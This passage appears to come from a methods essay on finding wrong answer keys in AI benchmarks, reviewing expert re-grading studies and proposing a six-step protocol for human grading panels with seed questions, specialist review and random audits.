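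Many of the revisions changed only the explanation or the notation, so these figures do not show that 46% of the answers were wrong. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the wording or the answer changed. Zhai and colleagues treat the rise as evidence that the corrections were right. But models had helped check the questions and propose repairs, so scores would also rise if the reviewers sometimes adopted an answer that the models shared.

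In other evaluations, experts reviewed disputed items and changed no answers. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), which asks what a given character would do in a situation, three experts each answered 176 questions without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 by comparing the keyed answer with the alternatives, and kept every key. Knowing the key may have encouraged that expert to agree with it. The questions also concern plausible behaviour, so a lone dissenter is less likely to know something that the others don't.

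*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents go ahead with an analysis only when the evidence justifies it. Experts reviewed 60 cases without seeing the official labels, and the expert majority disagreed with five of the labels. *DMAIC-Bench* recorded the disagreements but revised none of the labels, because its scoring system had been fixed before the review.

Many expert disagreements are over wording or minor details. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts agreed on 326 of 500 items about cancer patients' records. An adjudicator settled another 143, and the researchers excluded 31. Of the 143 disagreements, about three quarters involved equivalent answers or differences of no clinical importance, and only 8.4% were clinically significant. If the developer's graders disagree for similar reasons, the specialist will spend much of their time on wording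 unless the graders explain what they disagree about.

### A protocol for the panel

A developer who wants to find correct minority judgments could run the panel as follows:

1. Have each grader work alone and record a verdict, a prediction of the panel's vote and a confidence rating before any discussion. Show nobody a model's suggested grade.
2. Name the group whose vote the graders must predict, for example "the 25 chemistry graduates on this panel", and describe its members' training.
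3. Mix in seed questions that target known misconceptions, along with similar questions on which the popular answer is right.
4. Flag a grade if the minority's answer is surprisingly popular, or if graders who did well on the seed questions reject the majority's answer.
5. Send flagged grades to a specialist with a written reason for each answer, but without the vote counts. The specialist gives a verdict before reading the reasons and may then revise it. "Cannot be determined" is an allowed verdict.
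6. Add a random sample of unflagged grades, without telling the specialist which they are.

There is good evidence for collecting verdicts before graders discuss them. In Koriat's geography experiment, discussion made people less accurate on misleading statements. A model's suggestions can also influence graders. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 people, in which those who saw a language model's suggested labels moved their own labels towards them and became more confident, but didn't work any faster. The tasks were subjective, so the effect on questions of fact may differ.

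AI evaluations already use parts of the first step. Three reviewers for *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) judged 400 items without seeing each other's answers, then discussed their disagreements and recorded their reasons. Human graders who compared the work of AI agents for *PADMÉ* (2026) rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Neither group was asked to predict the vote.

No published study appears to have collected meta-predictions from human graders of AI answers. Ai and colleagues calculated predictions from language models' past answers, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's truth serum to train models. The effect of naming the group whose votes graders predict is also untested, although the problem with a vague group was clear when language models had to predict how "language models" in general would vote.

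Cooke's studies support using seed questions in general, but not seed questions chosen to expose misconceptions. GPQA Diamond might supply such questions for scientific subjects, since most outsiders got its questions wrong. The developer would need to check that the outsiders' wrong answers to each question clustered on one distractor, and that graders could not look up the published answer key.

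Researchers have tried flagging with models as the graders. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) had five models grade medical reasoning, and the criteria they disagreed about most were ones that an independent expert audit had also found unclear. But disagreement does not reveal a mistake that the models or people all make. *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of bioengineering questions, therefore had experts check 20 questions that all 21 models had answered correctly, as well as the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly.

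Withholding written comments until the specialist has given a verdict limits their influence but doesn't eliminate it. Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators gave a first verdict before reading the comments, and some then reported errors they had not seen at first. A developer should keep both verdicts to see how often the comments changed the specialist's mind and in which direction.

The random sample shows how many errors the flags miss. To save time, annotators for *Counsel* (2026) checked only the AI agents' runs in which a model had flagged an error, so they could not measure how many errors the models missed. *RealCompanion* (2026) checked 119 items that its automatic audit had not flagged and found no faults in the answers. When a random sample of *n* items contains no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is about 2.5% here. In the first example above, 75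 of the roughly 880 unflagged grades are wrong, so a random sample of 119 would contain about ten errors.

The developer can also use the specialist's verdicts on flagged grades to judge whether the method could safely overturn majorities without review. If the specialist sides with the minority on 13 of the first 20 flags, her long-run rate of doing so could plausibly be from 41% to 85%, so overturning could still do more harm than good. If she does so on 64 of 100, the range is about 54% to 73%, and overturning would probably be better than keeping the majority's grades, as long as she is accurate and the next set of questions resembles this one.
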